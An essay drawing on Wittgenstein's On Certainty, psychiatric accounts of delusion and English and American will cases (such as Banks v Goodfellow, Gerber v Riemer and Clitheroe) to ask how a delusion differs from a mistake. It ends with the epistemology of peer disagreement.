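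Some patients describe a loss of this kind. Bellaar quotes one who said that she no longer had any footing in the simplest everyday things. She said she was missing something that every child picks up naturally, and that it was not knowledge. Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who wrote a memoir of his illness, described meeting a man he knew called Schneider. He thought "This is Mr. Schneider" and then, involuntarily, "But why?" He could answer that the man's father had been called Schneider too, but this did not satisfy him, and he began to wonder why people have names at all. Wittgenstein says at §613 that if he doubted the identity of someone he had known for years, the doubt would drag everything else into chaos. Sofia Jeppsson (2021) also describes her own delusional episodes as a loss of bedrock, and says that they felt much like being in the grip of philosophical scepticism. But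 these reports come from people whose illness affected much of their experience. A man whose only delusion is that his wife is unfaithful may not have lost anything so general.

Lisa Bortolotti objects that a missing certainty doesn't explain why a delusion is fixed. If Bryan merely lacked the certainty that his arms can't move the sun, he might think one evening that his arms moved it and the next evening that his breathing did. Thomas Fuchs (2020) answers that the ordinary certainties first stop working, and the patient then restores some order by settling on a new certainty, which is the delusion. This explains the fixity, but it brings back Campbell's abnormal certainty and with it the problem of the patient who eats her supper.

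Ariso avoids this problem by agreeing that the patient loses a certainty but denying that she gains another. A basic certainty is connected to so many others that nobody can acquire one at will, though a person can lose one suddenly. JK may have lost the certainty that she was alive, and the best expression of her state may be "I do not feel alive". This distresses her, and since it doesn't occur to her that she might be ill, she looks for another explanation and takes the simplest, that she is dead. On this account, she is sure that she has lost something but may have reservations about her explanation, and she can easily confuse the loss with the explanation. That would explain why patients can sound certain and still find their delusions hard to believe. Ariso thinks a clinician could help a Capgras patient to say "I cannot recognize my relative when I look at this person", which leaves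 open that the person *is* her relative.

Perhaps Bryan had lost the ordinary sense of which movements were his own, so that the sun's sinking felt like something he was doing. Nobody has shown that he felt this. If he did, he had something close to a ground for what he said. Like Maher's account, Ariso's therefore makes some of the strangest delusions look more like mistakes, although Ariso starts from a lost certainty and Maher from an odd perception.

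Ariso limits this account to what Robert Klee calls stark delusions, which could not be true. Klee's "pedestrian" delusions, such as those about unfaithful wives or government spies, might be true. Ariso classes these as mistakes in Wittgenstein's sense because they don't deny any basic certainty, but a belief can meet that condition and still have no grounds in what the person knows.

He adds that some of these patients are "possibility-blind". A possibility-blind husband can no longer make sense of the idea that his wife might be faithful, so he finds offers of proof absurd. A merely stubborn husband says the proof is forged, which shows he knows what it would prove if genuine. The distinction is real, but it puts the line between delusion and stubbornness in an odd place. By Ariso's standard, the Marta who thinks the railway printed a new timetable to keep her in town is only being stubborn.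 So is anyone who treats all contrary evidence as part of the plot, although this is one of the most familiar ways deluded people talk.

### More than one kind of certainty

Svetlana Bardina (2018) draws on Moyal-Sharrock's work to defend Campbell's idea. As Gipps reports, Moyal-Sharrock holds that basic certainties are indubitable, foundational, nonempirical, grammatical, ineffable and enacted. She also divides them into kinds, some about a single person's life and others common to all human beings. Since these features appear differently in each kind, Bardina suggests that delusions may be a further kind, in which the features appear in their own way. A delusion could then contradict what everyone else takes for granted and still be a basic certainty.

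She can therefore say that Bryan is certain without claiming that his certainty is just like other people's certainty that they have hands. But basic certainties are supposed to be "ineffable", meaning that people don't state them in ordinary talk, and Bryan did state his. They are also supposed to be enacted, yet patients who practise double bookkeeping don't act on their delusions. One could reply that delusions show these features in an unusual way, but the more often this reply is needed, the less it explains to call delusions basic certainties.

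In *The Certainties of Delusion*, Ohlhorst gives up the claim that all delusions are basic certainties. He defines a *certainty* as a belief that someone holds with such conviction that no other belief or evidence would change how convinced she is. He is certain in this sense that Santa Claus does not exist. He keeps the word *hinge* for a certainty whose loss would also change many of the person's other beliefs. If the king of §92 gave up his certainty, for example, ruins would become evidence of earlier people, and he would have to accept that his grandmothers had really given birth to his parents. Ohlhorst argues that delusions are certainties, though most of them are not hinges:

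1. Delusions are beliefs.
2. Evidence does not control delusions.
3. Certainties are beliefs that evidence does not control.
4. No other class of beliefs that evidence does not control could include delusions.
5. Therefore, delusions are certainties.

Ohlhorst uses "belief" in the first premise to mean only that the person takes something to be true. Most deluded people believe their delusions in this sense, though Bellaar would deny that the patient who eats her supper does.

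Patients often cite evidence for their delusions, such as the way cars are parked in the street, which seems to contradict the second premise. Ohlhorst replies that the cars are evidence of persecution only for someone who is already sure that he is being persecuted. That is plausible for the cars, but DS, the Capgras patient who accepted for a time that the impostor had gone to China, changed his mind about the man in front of him because of what that man told him. Ohlhorst starts from the ICD-11 definition, which allows for brief changes like this, but his own definition of a certainty rules them out because it requires that *no* evidence would make a difference.

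The third premise follows from his definition. He admits the fourth is the most questionable, and defends it by arguing against the alternatives. If delusions formed a class of their own, he says, we would have explained nothing. He argues that they can't be assumptions, because people drop an assumption when the evidence goes against it, or imaginings, because people don't take what they merely imagine to be true. They also can't all be false memories, since patients who say they are dead don't report remembering their deaths.

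He does not consider half-beliefs. A woman who half believes that thirteen is an unlucky number may avoid row thirteen on an aeroplane regardless of the accident figures. Evidence doesn't control her belief, but she is far from certain of it. Some patients who call their own delusions hard to believe, and who do little about them, may be more like her than like a woman who is sure that she has hands. The fourth premise looks false for these patients.

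Ohlhorst's view still explains isolation better than Campbell's does. If Bryan has merely added one conviction to otherwise ordinary beliefs, he can still know that the sun set every day before he was born, and never ask who was setting it then. In *Rationalism*, Ohlhorst defends the stronger view that all delusions are hinges, though very narrow ones. His earlier view seems better because, as he noticed in 2021, a hinge with few consequences hardly fits his own definition of a hinge.

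### What could make a certainty disordered?

Ohlhorst counts both his conviction about Santa Claus and Bryan's about the sun as certainties, so he needs something other than a lack of grounds to mark Bryan's as disordered. He doesn't think the difference can be that nobody else shares Bryan's conviction, and the websites about mind control support him. So does *folie à deux*, in which one person adopts another's delusion. The two are usually close and cut off from other people, and are often a parent and child.

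He prefers to look at what a certainty does. Ordinary certainties enable people to think and act, while delusions get in the way. He compares delusions to leukaemia cells, which are white blood cells that don't function as they should. The shipwrecked sailor was able to find his four lost days because he took it for granted that the sun and moon keep their own times. If Bryan relied on his conviction in the same way, he could not trust an almanac, because the time of sunset would depend on when he did his exercises.

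Gipps mentions a psychoanalytic view on which delusions are useful because they hold a fragmenting mind together. This is no objection if the test is whether a certainty helps with inquiry, since something can steady a person without helping him find anything out. The king is a bigger problem for that test, because nobody need think he is ill, even though his certainty prevents him from learning anything from a fossil and does far more damage to his inquiries than Bryan's certainty seems to have done to Bryan's inquiries.

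The king differs from Bryan in how he became certain. Ohlhorst thinks something unusual in the brain probably produces delusions, since antipsychotic drugs relieve them, but he finds this uninformative because we usually take the delusion itself as evidence that something is wrong with the brain. But we can ask where a belief came from without examining anyone's brain. The king acquired his certainty by growing up among people who held it. Bryan presumably grew up watching the sun go down by itself like everyone else, and his conviction came later, without anyone teaching it to him.

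If a belief's origin determines whether it is a delusion or a mistake, then in *folie à deux* one person can be deluded and the other mistaken, though they believe the same thing. Suppose a mother has a delusion that the neighbours are poisoning the water, and her small daughter believes it because her mother says so. Ohlhorst notes that the second person in such a pair may have an illness of her own, but suppose the girl is well. She is then mistaken rather than deluded, because her belief fits what she knows and she has a ground for it, since her mother has been right about the stairs, the kettle and the names of the streets.

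## How do courts tell a mistaken belief from an insane delusion?

Suppose the mother who thinks the neighbours are poisoning the water also decides that her brother supplies the poison, and leaves him out of her will. He can ask a court to set the will aside if she was deluded, but he would probably get nothing if she had merely misread a laboratory report.

In England and the United States, a will that rests on a mistake usually stands. If a father leaves out his son because he wrongly thinks the son is rich, judges will not correct the will. If they did, they would have to examine the reasons behind every will after the death of the one person who could explain them. But a will can fail if it results from what courts call an *insane delusion*, a false belief that comes from an unsound mind rather than ordinary error. Judges in these cases therefore have to draw something like Wittgenstein's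 distinction and give reasons for where they draw it.

### The English rule

In *Dew v Clark* (1826), Sir John Nicholl set aside the will of Ely Stott, who had an extreme aversion to his only daughter. Falk (2021), in *Clitheroe v Bond*, quotes two descriptions of insane delusion from a report of Nicholl's judgment. In the first, people believe in things that exist only in their imagination, and "neither argument nor proof can convince them" otherwise. The second, which Nicholl took from one of the barristers, is belief in facts "which no rational person would have believed".

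A belief can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the other. A gullible man may believe an absurd story but drop it as soon as someone challenges it. A proud man may form a sensible suspicion and then refuse to give it up, whatever evidence he is shown. Nicholl seems to have wanted evidence on both points, since he said that a court should find out what foundation in truth the belief had and what people had done to remove the belief.

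Some later judges were harsher, reasoning that the mind is indivisible, so a delusion on any subject makes the whole mind unsound and the will void. Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn rejected this view in *Banks v. Goodfellow* (1870). John Banks had once been in an asylum, and he still believed that evil spirits and a dead man named Featherstone Alexander pursued him. He left his property to the niece who lived with him. On the day he gave instructions for the will, he also worked out the rent on his cottages, offered his agent a lease at slightly less, and refused a cheque because there was no bank nearby.

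The jury upheld the will and Cockburn agreed. He argued that the law lets people make wills because it assumes that a rational will distributes property better than any fixed rule could, so a delusion that leaves someone able to make a rational will is no reason to take that right away. He required that a person making a will understand what a will does, what property he has and who has a claim on him. He also required that no disorder of the mind "poison his affections" and that no insane delusion lead him to leave his property in a way he otherwise would not have. Banks's delusions had nothing to do with his niece.

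A court therefore has to decide both whether a belief was a delusion and whether it affected the will. Nobody doubted that Banks was deluded. For harder cases, Sir James Hannen told jurors in *Boughton v Knight* (1873) to ask whether they could understand how "any man in possession of his senses" could have believed such a thing. If they could not, the man was not sane. This test is close to Murphy's proposal about everyday explanations, and a juror who knows too little about the person raises the same problem as the young doctor.

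### Any evidence, however slight

Some American courts asked instead whether there was evidence for the belief. In *Gerber v. Riemer*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, Currie (1957) describes two strict versions of this rule. In California, a belief was not an insane delusion if it rested on any fact in evidence, "however slight". In Illinois, a belief was an insane delusion only if there was "no evidence" for it at all.

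This any-evidence test is the closest thing in law to the grounds test. The two agree in an earlier Wisconsin case, *Estate of Bickner* (1951). An old widower stood in his barn, watched his nephew and the nephew's wife carry rugs and figurines out of his house, and concluded that they were stealing from him. They testified that his late wife had given them these things. The trial judge called his belief an insane delusion, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the belief had a basis in fact. The widower knew whose house it was and what he had seen, and the only thing he didn't know about was the gift. His belief closely fits Wittgenstein's description of a mistake at §74.

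The two tests differ in other cases. Under the any-evidence test, a single supporting fact can keep a belief from counting as an insane delusion, even if the belief conflicts with everything else the person knows. If the patient who thought his wife unfaithful because a lamp-post was unlit had disinherited her, lawyers defending his will could cite the unlit lamp as evidence. The test also lets lawyers use evidence that the dead person never considered, which can't have been that person's ground for the belief.

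A good practical argument for the any-evidence test is that it restrains jurors, who naturally feel sorry for a disinherited widow and may be tempted to call any hurtful false belief insane. The test leaves them little room to do so if there is any evidence for the belief. But many people with delusions can point to some evidence, so the test would protect many of their wills too. Currie quotes a commentary in the *Marquette Law Review*, which found that courts often did not follow the test in practice. They had found insane delusions despite slight evidence, including beliefs "magnified beyond all reasonable proportion" from some small beginning.

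### The jelly and the insect powder

*Gerber v. Riemer* concerned the disputed will of Mrs Riemer, a former schoolteacher in Milwaukee who played bridge, studied the harp and invested money shrewdly. From 1947 she told her nurse and neighbours that her husband was trying to kill her. She said he had put Babo, a cleaning powder, in the jelly. She barricaded her bedroom door at night with crossed knives. Her husband once ate some of the jelly in front of her to show that it was harmless, but she still believed he was poisoning it. In 1953 she gave a probation officer some powder she believed was poison, and the city laboratory found no poisonous metals in it.

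The defenders of her will pointed to facts about Mr Riemer. He kept insect powder for his roses under the kitchen sink, and when the cleaner moved it to the basement he put it back. He nailed pieces of metal to the soles of his shoes, and the cleaner also testified that he had thrown one of these shoes at his wife. Under the strict rule, the poison in the kitchen looks like at least slight evidence that he meant to poison her.

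Currie asked instead whether there was "any evidence from which a sane person could draw the conclusion" that Mrs Riemer drew, and held that the trial judge could properly find none. He noted that most of the odd behaviour dated from around 1953, while her fears went back to 1947, and that the shoe incident came three months after she made the will. An event can't be the ground for a belief formed before it happened, though it may later help the person keep that belief.

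He also cited *Ballantine v. Proudfoot* (1885), in which a Mrs Stewart believed that her daughter and son-in-law were trying to poison her. According to some witnesses, the couple had said insulting things about her chastity. The judges did not try to find out whether they had, because the insults did not seem to be "the real cause" of her aversion. Her belief was not based on the insults, just as the superstitious lawyer's was not based on his argument.

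Mrs Riemer's own account gave her a better ground for her fear. She wrote to her niece that her husband had admitted in front of the probation officer to putting poison in a bottle, and had told the nurse, "I'll get her yet." Such remarks would have given her excellent reason to fear him, but the officer and the nurse both testified, and neither reported hearing anything of the kind. Currie concluded that she had imagined the remarks and gave her letters little weight. This reasoning matches §74, which requires a mistake to fit into what the person *rightly* knows, because Mrs Riemer's fear fitted what she merely thought she knew.

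Currie quotes a 1908 Arkansas decision in which the court said that what no sane mind would believe "does not rise to the dignity of evidence". On this view the insect powder is no evidence of a plot, because no sane person would infer a plot from it. That is probably right, but asking about evidence was attractive mainly because a court could look for a ground first and use the answer to decide whether the belief was sane. Now the court must first decide what a sane person could believe, which takes it back to Hannen's question.

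### A jealous husband's will

Frank and Florence Honigman married in 1916 and made a substantial fortune together from restaurants and bars in New York. Around the time of his cancer operation in 1954, Frank began telling friends and strangers that she was unfaithful. He said she hid men in closets and under the bed, and hauled them up to her bedroom from the street with bed sheets. In April 1956, a month before he died, he made a will that left her little more than the minimum the law required, and most of that only for her lifetime.

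A jury found that Honigman had not been of sound mind, but an appeal court overruled the jury. New York's highest court then ordered a new trial by four votes to three in *In re the Probate of the Will of Honigman*, with Dye (1960) writing for the majority.

The defenders of the will offered four items as a reasonable basis for the husband's belief. A family friend, Mr Krauss, had sent a sentimental anniversary card addressed to Florence alone. They also cited an alleged compromising letter, which nobody produced, and the fact that Florence always answered the telephone. Finally, Honigman had told a witness that when Florence once asked what time he would be back, he hid in a park to watch the house and saw Krauss go in. That would be real evidence if true, but it rested only on what Honigman had told the witness, and Florence denied it.

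For Dye, the issue was whether Honigman had "any reasonable basis" for his belief, not whether his wife was unfaithful. He held that the jury could disregard the four items, or even treat such "trivia" as further signs of an irrational belief, so the card could count for either side. It gave Honigman some slight ground for suspecting Krauss but none for his belief about the bed sheets. Whether he had any evidence therefore depends on which belief is at issue. A court that describes the belief simply as "his wife was unfaithful" will find a ground for it much more easily.

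Judge Fuld, dissenting from Dye, was willing to assume that the belief was "completely groundless and unjust", but he denied that this made Honigman deluded. He quoted an earlier New York decision, *Clapp v. Fullerton*, in which the court said that the right to make a will depends "neither on the justice of his prejudices nor the soundness of his reasoning". Fuld also thought Honigman had sound reasons for the will apart from any delusion, because his wife had her own money and he wanted to help his siblings in Europe. Dye answered that a will fails if a delusion *might* have affected it.

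Fuld's general point is right, since many sane husbands and wives have groundless suspicions. It is weaker when applied to Honigman, who believed in a string of extraordinary events in his own house and kept telling people about them for about two years. But he once said he was "sick in the head" and went to see a psychiatrist, so he may have been at least partly open to the idea that the fault was his own.

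New York judges had earlier divided over a similar case. Ernest Hargrove believed that two children born to his wife during their marriage were not his, and left everything to a friend's widow. Ten of the twelve jurors found that this belief was an insane delusion (Townley, 1941), but the appeal court upheld the will. According to a case brief, Lexplug's *In re Proving the Last Will & Testament of Hargrove*, the circumstances that gave the belief a "rational basis" included a formal affidavit in which Hargrove said that his wife had confessed. Mrs Riemer also wrote that her husband had confessed, but this did not help her will. The cases differ because two disinterested witnesses could be expected to confirm her story and did not. Even so, they show how much depends on whether a judge accepts the believer's own account of the grounds for the belief.

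### Could anyone have corrected her?

A rival test depends on what the person would have done if someone had shown her the truth. The textbook *Williams on Wills* defines a delusion as something that no rational person could believe and that the person cannot be reasoned out of. The second condition resembles both the correction reading of §74 and the psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief. It is hard for a court to apply because the person is dead, and perhaps nobody ever tried to reason her out of the belief.

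This happened with Jean Clitheroe, an Englishwoman who took to her bed after her elder daughter, Debs, died of cancer in 2009. She made two wills leaving almost everything to her son, John, and hardly anything to her surviving daughter, Sue, whom she called a shopaholic and a thief. She also came to insist that Sue had lied about her father sexually abusing her. Yet Jean herself had found the father's letters describing the abuse, and had divorced him.

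The trial judge rejected both wills. He held that nobody had to show that Jean could not be reasoned out of her beliefs. John appealed, relying on a psychiatrist who had seen no sign that anyone had tried to persuade her otherwise and so found it hard to call her beliefs fixed.

Falk agreed with John that a delusion must be more than "a simple mistake which could be corrected", and that it must be irrational and fixed. She did not agree that a court must find that argument would have failed to change the person's mind. That would require proof of something hypothetical, and a will's validity might depend on whether somebody happened to challenge the person while they were alive. A failed attempt to persuade the person is good evidence that a belief was fixed, but Falk allowed other evidence too. The belief may be extreme in itself, like that of a woman in an earlier case who thought she was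 one of the Trinity. The person may have formed and kept it despite clear contrary evidence that they plainly knew about. Or they may have had no rational basis for forming and keeping it.

Jean's belief about the abuse shows why this is better than the textbook's rule. People usually correct a mistake by supplying a missing fact, as the clerk did for Marta. But Jean had found the letters herself, so Sue had nothing new to tell her. The remaining innocent explanation is that Jean had forgotten the letters, and Falk says a court must rule that out before it calls such a belief a delusion.

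In this approach, a lack of grounds is evidence that a belief is fixed, but the deciding question is whether it is fixed. A groundless belief like the nurse's may not be, and Falk was careful not to assume otherwise. The trial judge had counted Jean's belief that Sue had stolen some crystal ornaments as a delusion, but in one note Jean only "wondered" whether someone had stolen them, and later she wondered whether they were still in a loft. Her suspicion may have been baseless, but it was not clearly fixed. Falk also doubted that "shopaholic" could express a delusion, since it is more an opinion about someone's behaviour than a belief about a fact.

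### Noises at a farm

The High Court's January 2026 ruling in *Helen Ginger & Ors v Robert Mickleburgh & Ors* tests these ideas on a belief that several people shared. Michael Gwilliam lived alone in a farmhouse in the Forest of Dean. In late 2013 he began to hear banging and revving engines at night and to see bright lights. He believed his neighbours were trying to drive him out so they could buy the farm cheaply. His daughters believed him at first. Later, people standing next to him while he heard the noises heard nothing. After he produced an air rifle and spoke of hurting the man he blamed, doctors had him detained in hospital for about two weeks. In December 2014 he made a will that left three-quarters of his estate to his sister, her sons and his companion, and only a quarter to his four daughters. He thought his daughters had plotted to have him detained so they could get his property.

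The judge held that both beliefs were delusions and that the will was void. He considered whether hunters' lamps or tinnitus could explain what Gwilliam perceived, and rejected both explanations. On Maher's view of delusion, the noises would still give Gwilliam a ground. The judge put more weight on the other evidence available to Gwilliam, whose daughters, old friends and doctors had all told him that nothing was there. Gwilliam could not even consider that he might be wrong.

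The belief about the daughters is harder to classify, because more of it was true. Gwilliam's daughter Helen had gone to his doctor, armed police had come to the house, and his former wife had removed antiques while he was in hospital. These facts would surely count as slight evidence in California. But the judge traced the belief back to the noises. Because Gwilliam was sure they were real, he could see no honest reason for Helen to call a doctor, so he assumed a greedy one. 5 Stone Buildings' *Things that (don’t) go bump in the night* (2026), a commentary from the daughters' side, notes that this reasoning could apply to anyone who tries to help a deluded person and is then cut out of the will. The belief about the daughters would not be a mistake on the grounds test either, like the belief of the man who thought his neighbour had bugged the kitchen.

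Gwilliam also accused another daughter, Emily, of stealing silver that he had in fact asked her to sell. The judge thought that his memory was at fault. The court therefore attributed two of his three false beliefs about his family and neighbours to delusion and the third to forgetting.

Gwilliam's sister and his companion shared his beliefs about the neighbours and the daughters, and repeated them to him. The daughters argued that this was fraud, but the High Court found that both women sincerely believed what they said. The judge thought that their beliefs might reflect "their own credulousness and cynicism". He had to decide only whether the women were honest, not whether they were deluded. Still, his explanation is the kind that people give for a mistake. The women had poor grounds for their beliefs, but of a familiar kind. The sister disliked Gwilliam's former wife and was ready to think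 badly of her children, and Gwilliam told both women about the noises with complete conviction.

Successful claims like this are rare. 5 Stone Buildings knows of only one other reported since the *Clitheroe* judgment of 2021.

### Judging a delusion as if it were true

English criminal law has treated some delusions very differently. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot and killed the Prime Minister's private secretary. A jury found him not guilty because of insanity, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law. The judges answered that if a person has a *partial delusion*, meaning he is deluded about one matter but otherwise sane, a court should judge him as if the facts he imagined were real. A man who kills someone he thinks is about to kill him therefore escapes punishment, but a man who kills in revenge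 for an imagined injury to his character and fortune is punished, because revenge would be no defence even if the injury were real.

Under this rule, courts don't ask whether the belief had a ground. If they applied it to wills, they would uphold nearly all the wills they now set aside for delusion. For example, if Mr Riemer had really been putting cleaning powder in the jelly, his wife would have had good reason to leave him nothing. The rule makes more sense in a criminal trial, where the court must decide how much to blame a person for acting on a belief. In a will case, the judge must decide whether to give effect to a decision, which is only as sound as the belief that produced it.

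The rule that judges laid down in 1843 for criminal trials assumes that a man who is deluded about one thing can reason normally about what to do next. The judges expected a man who wrongly believed that an enemy had ruined him to remember that revenge is illegal. Cockburn thought that a deluded man could sometimes reason normally, as Banks seems to have done when he let his cottages, but he left it to the jury to decide in each case.

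The same problem arises in self-defence. In England, a defendant may rely on an honest mistake about what was happening, even an unreasonable one. A householder who mistakes a meter reader for a burglar does not need good grounds for his belief, but he may use only as much force as would be reasonable if it were true. In *R v Oye* (2013), Seun Oye threw crockery at police officers and later broke an officer's jaw, believing that the police were agents of evil spirits. His lawyers argued that the force he used was reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be.

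The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, holding that an insane person's delusions cannot set the standard of what is reasonable. But the psychiatrists agreed that the defendant had been legally insane at the time, so the court replaced his convictions with verdicts of not guilty by reason of insanity. Unlike an ordinary acquittal, that verdict allows a judge to order hospital treatment or supervision. A man who hits a police officer in the sincere but groundless belief that the officer is an attacker may therefore go home if he panicked in the dark, but go to hospital if he was psychotic.

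## Can I find out that I am deluded and not just mistaken?

People can suspect that something is wrong with their own minds, as the jealous Frank Honigman did when he went to see a psychiatrist. It is less clear what they can do about the suspicion, because they have to assess it, as Honigman did, with the same mind they suspect.

Finding out about a mistake raises no such difficulty. When Marta learns that her train has gone, she relies on the same eyes, memory and common sense that she used to read the old leaflet. She was misled by one out-of-date leaflet, so she has no reason to trust herself less about anything except leaflets. Wittgenstein thought he would be much worse off if he were wrong about his own address, since he would then have no guarantee that anything he said was true (§69). If he can't trust his memory of an address he has used for months (§70), why should he trust his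 reading of the rent book that a neighbour holds up to correct him? He also thought that if everyone told him a friend had never had the name he had always known him by, he would lose the foundation of all his judging (§614).

From the outside, this claim is too strong. John Banks thought that evil spirits pursued him, yet he could still work out the rent on his cottages. But a man who has just discovered that he is wrong about his address doesn't know how much else he is wrong about. His friends can check this using memories that nobody has questioned.

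### Waking up

In the last week of his life, Wittgenstein considered how he might discover that he had been deluded. Suppose he suddenly woke up, so to speak, and said that he had only imagined his name was L. W. He might then wake up again and call that thought a strange fancy (§642). He grants that after some awakenings a person never again doubts what was real (§643). But he says such cases don't discredit the words "I can't be making a mistake about this", because if they did, they would discredit every assertion (§644). He concludes that he can't be making a mistake, but that he may one day think he sees, "rightly or wrongly", that he was not competent to judge (§645).

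Suppose that the grandmother who believed there were strangers in the attic recovers from her infection and says, correctly, that she was confused. A man who is falling ill may say the same of his healthy years, that he was asleep and only now sees what his neighbours are up to. Both feel that they have woken up, so neither can tell from that feeling whether they are right. But the grandmother has other evidence, because she knows when the fever began and her daughter looked in the attic.

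She also describes her discovery in the past tense. Nobody can sensibly say "There are strangers in the attic, and I am wrong about that", because anyone who fully accepts that a belief is false has already given it up. (Patients who call their own delusions bizarre seem to be partway to giving them up.) The same is true of mistakes. But Marta can rely on sound judgement as soon as she gives up her belief, while the woman may have to get well first.

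Once she is well, she still has to decide whether she was deluded or just mistaken. Under the grounds test, that depends on whether she had a ground for her belief. She remembers a creak overhead. It may have led her to think of strangers, or she may have heard it as footsteps because she already believed they were there. She may not remember which, and people are good at finding reasons afterwards for what they believed.

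Wittgenstein argues that adding "unless I am deluded" to everything one says would be senseless, because one would have to insert the clause into every language-game (§627). At §658 he imagines someone asking whether he might be in the grip of a delusion now and find out later, this time using *Wahn*, the psychiatrists' word. He answers that one could raise the same question about every line of the multiplication table. A doubt that applies equally to everything gives no reason to check any one thing. Honigman's doubt was more useful, since it concerned his own health and led him to see a doctor.

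In the last remark of the book, an objector grants that Wittgenstein can't be mistaken about such things as sitting at a table and writing (§675), but asks whether he might be under anaesthetic (*in der Narkose*, §676). Wittgenstein replies that an unconscious man is not really talking and thinking. That may be a good answer about anaesthetics, but many drugs and illnesses leave people awake and talking. The woman with the infection really was thinking about her attic, so §676 doesn't help someone who wonders whether he is in *her* condition.

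### Descartes and the madmen

René Descartes faced the problem three centuries earlier, in the first of his *Meditations* (1641), where he set aside any belief he could find a reason to doubt. The senses sometimes deceive people about small or distant things, but to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, or that his hands were his own, he would have to compare himself with madmen who insist that they are kings when they are paupers, or that they are made of glass. Descartes dismisses the comparison in a sentence, saying that such people are mad and that he would seem just as mad if he took them as a model. He turns at once to dreams, in which he has often seemed to be sitting by the fire while he was in bed.

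Descartes's refusal to compare himself with lunatics is no evidence that he is sane, since a man who thinks he is made of glass could refuse too. Michel Foucault, in his history of madness (1961), took the passage to show that Descartes excluded madness from philosophy by assuming that a person who is thinking can't be mad. Jacques Derrida replied that Descartes was only moving to a better example, since a dreamer can be wrong about even more than a madman. Derrida has a point, because Descartes soon supposes that a powerful deceiver makes him go wrong whenever he adds two and three, which is at least as bad as thinking he is made of glass.

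Harry Frankfurt suggested that Descartes had a more practical motive for setting the madmen aside. Descartes wanted to find out what a reasonable person can doubt, and he could not begin unless he took himself to be reasonable. On this account, he assumed that he was sane without having found it out.

### Two diners and a bill

People more often begin to doubt their own judgement because someone disagrees with them than by reflecting alone, as Descartes did by his fire. Philosophers have studied a very ordinary case of such disagreement.

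Ruth and Tom agree to add a 20 per cent tip to their $71.20 dinner bill, split the total evenly and round each share up to the next dollar. Ruth calculates that half the bill is $35.60 and the tip on that is $7.12, which makes $42.72, so each owes $43. Tom, who is as good at this as she is, says $45, which is what he would get if he added 25 per cent by mistake. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that both diners should lose confidence and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Ruth has to judge who slipped without relying on the sum in dispute. She can't say "It's $43, so Tom has slipped", because Tom could say the same about $45.

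Suppose Ruth and Tom each get one such sum in twenty wrong. Before Tom speaks, Ruth should be 95 per cent sure of her answer. The chance that she is right and he is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the chance that he is right and she is wrong is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.0025. So if they disagree, each answer is about 49 per cent likely to be right.

Now suppose that Tom says $450, though the whole bill with the tip is only $85.44. Christensen thinks that Ruth can keep her answer almost untouched. Her certainty that $450 is wrong is not enough to justify this, as his second example shows. Tom holds one of a million lottery tickets, and his number is the sum of three figures printed on it. Ruth adds them, sees no match with the winning number, and is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that he has lost. Then Tom adds them and says he has won. If each of them makes a slip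 one time in twenty, and wrong sums are spread evenly over a million numbers, the chance that he has won is now about 49 per cent. It is this high because a wrong sum that happened to match the winning number would be almost as improbable as a winning ticket.

The difference is in how they reached their answers. In the restaurant, Ruth can check that her share isn't bigger than the whole bill, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. If she had got $450 herself, she would have rejected it. She has no reason to think Tom made this check, and good reason to think he didn't.

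### What Ruth knows about herself

Suppose instead that both did the sum several times, on paper and with a calculator, and still disagree about whether the answer is $43 or $45. Ordinary slips are now so unlikely that something odd must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk or ill. Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, holds that how much a disagreement should change a person's confidence depends on how much justified confidence she started with and on what she knows about her own situation. Ruth knows that she isn't joking, hasn't been drinking and was paying attention. She can't know these things about Tom nearly as well.

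Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, accepts this explanation and adds that Ruth is not arguing in a circle, because she could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill. He also explains why the same knowledge hardly helps her when they do the sum once in their heads. The table illustrates this with invented figures, and its last column leaves out cases in which both are wrong.

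| How they worked | Ordinary slip, for each | Something wrong with Ruth | Joke, lie or malfunction on Tom's side | Chance that Ruth is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in their heads | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50.5% |
| Repeatedly, with a calculator | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 98.9% |
| Repeatedly, but Ruth's feeling well proves nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

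A deluded person could fill in the second row as confidently as Ruth does. Michael Gwilliam, who heard engines at night when the people beside him heard nothing, could have been sure that he was awake, sober and sincere. Christensen says most malfunctions that distort reasoning come with warning signs, such as dizziness, patterns moving on the wall, or memories of taking a drug. Many delusions have no such signs. If that is right, the deluded man belongs in the third row but can't tell from his own experience that he isn't in the second.

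Ruth knows better than Tom whether she is joking, and this would be true even if she were deluded. The objection affects only her knowledge that her mind is working properly, which is much weaker because she would probably feel the same if it weren't. Lackey's explanation therefore gives Ruth a much better reason to suspect that Tom is joking than to suspect that his mind, rather than hers, is malfunctioning.

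Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, doubts that high confidence explains anything here, for much the same reason as the lottery ticket suggests. He looks instead at how firmly a person can estimate each side's reliability. Suppose Ruth knows she is right 90 per cent of the time about some subject, while a stranger is equally likely to be right 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the time. The chances that he would disagree with her are then 22, 18 and 14 per cent respectively, so if he does disagree, she has some reason to lower her estimate of his reliability. If he says that disguised lizards run the world's governments, she can lower that estimate a great deal, because she had little to base it on.

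Gwilliam's daughters and old friends were among those who contradicted him. He had decades of evidence about how reliable they were, so by Worsnip's standard he couldn't dismiss them as he might have dismissed a stranger.

The number of people who disagree also matters. Christensen imagines a student who keeps disagreeing with a stranger about questions in meteorology, until it seems likely that one of them is hopeless at the subject. Suppose one person in a hundred is hopeless at it, and the student puts his own chance of being hopeless at only one in ten thousand. The odds are then a hundred to one that the stranger is the hopeless one. But if five strangers all contradict him, and each reached the same views independently, the chance that all five are hopeless is one in ten billion. The odds are then a million to one that the student is the hopeless one.

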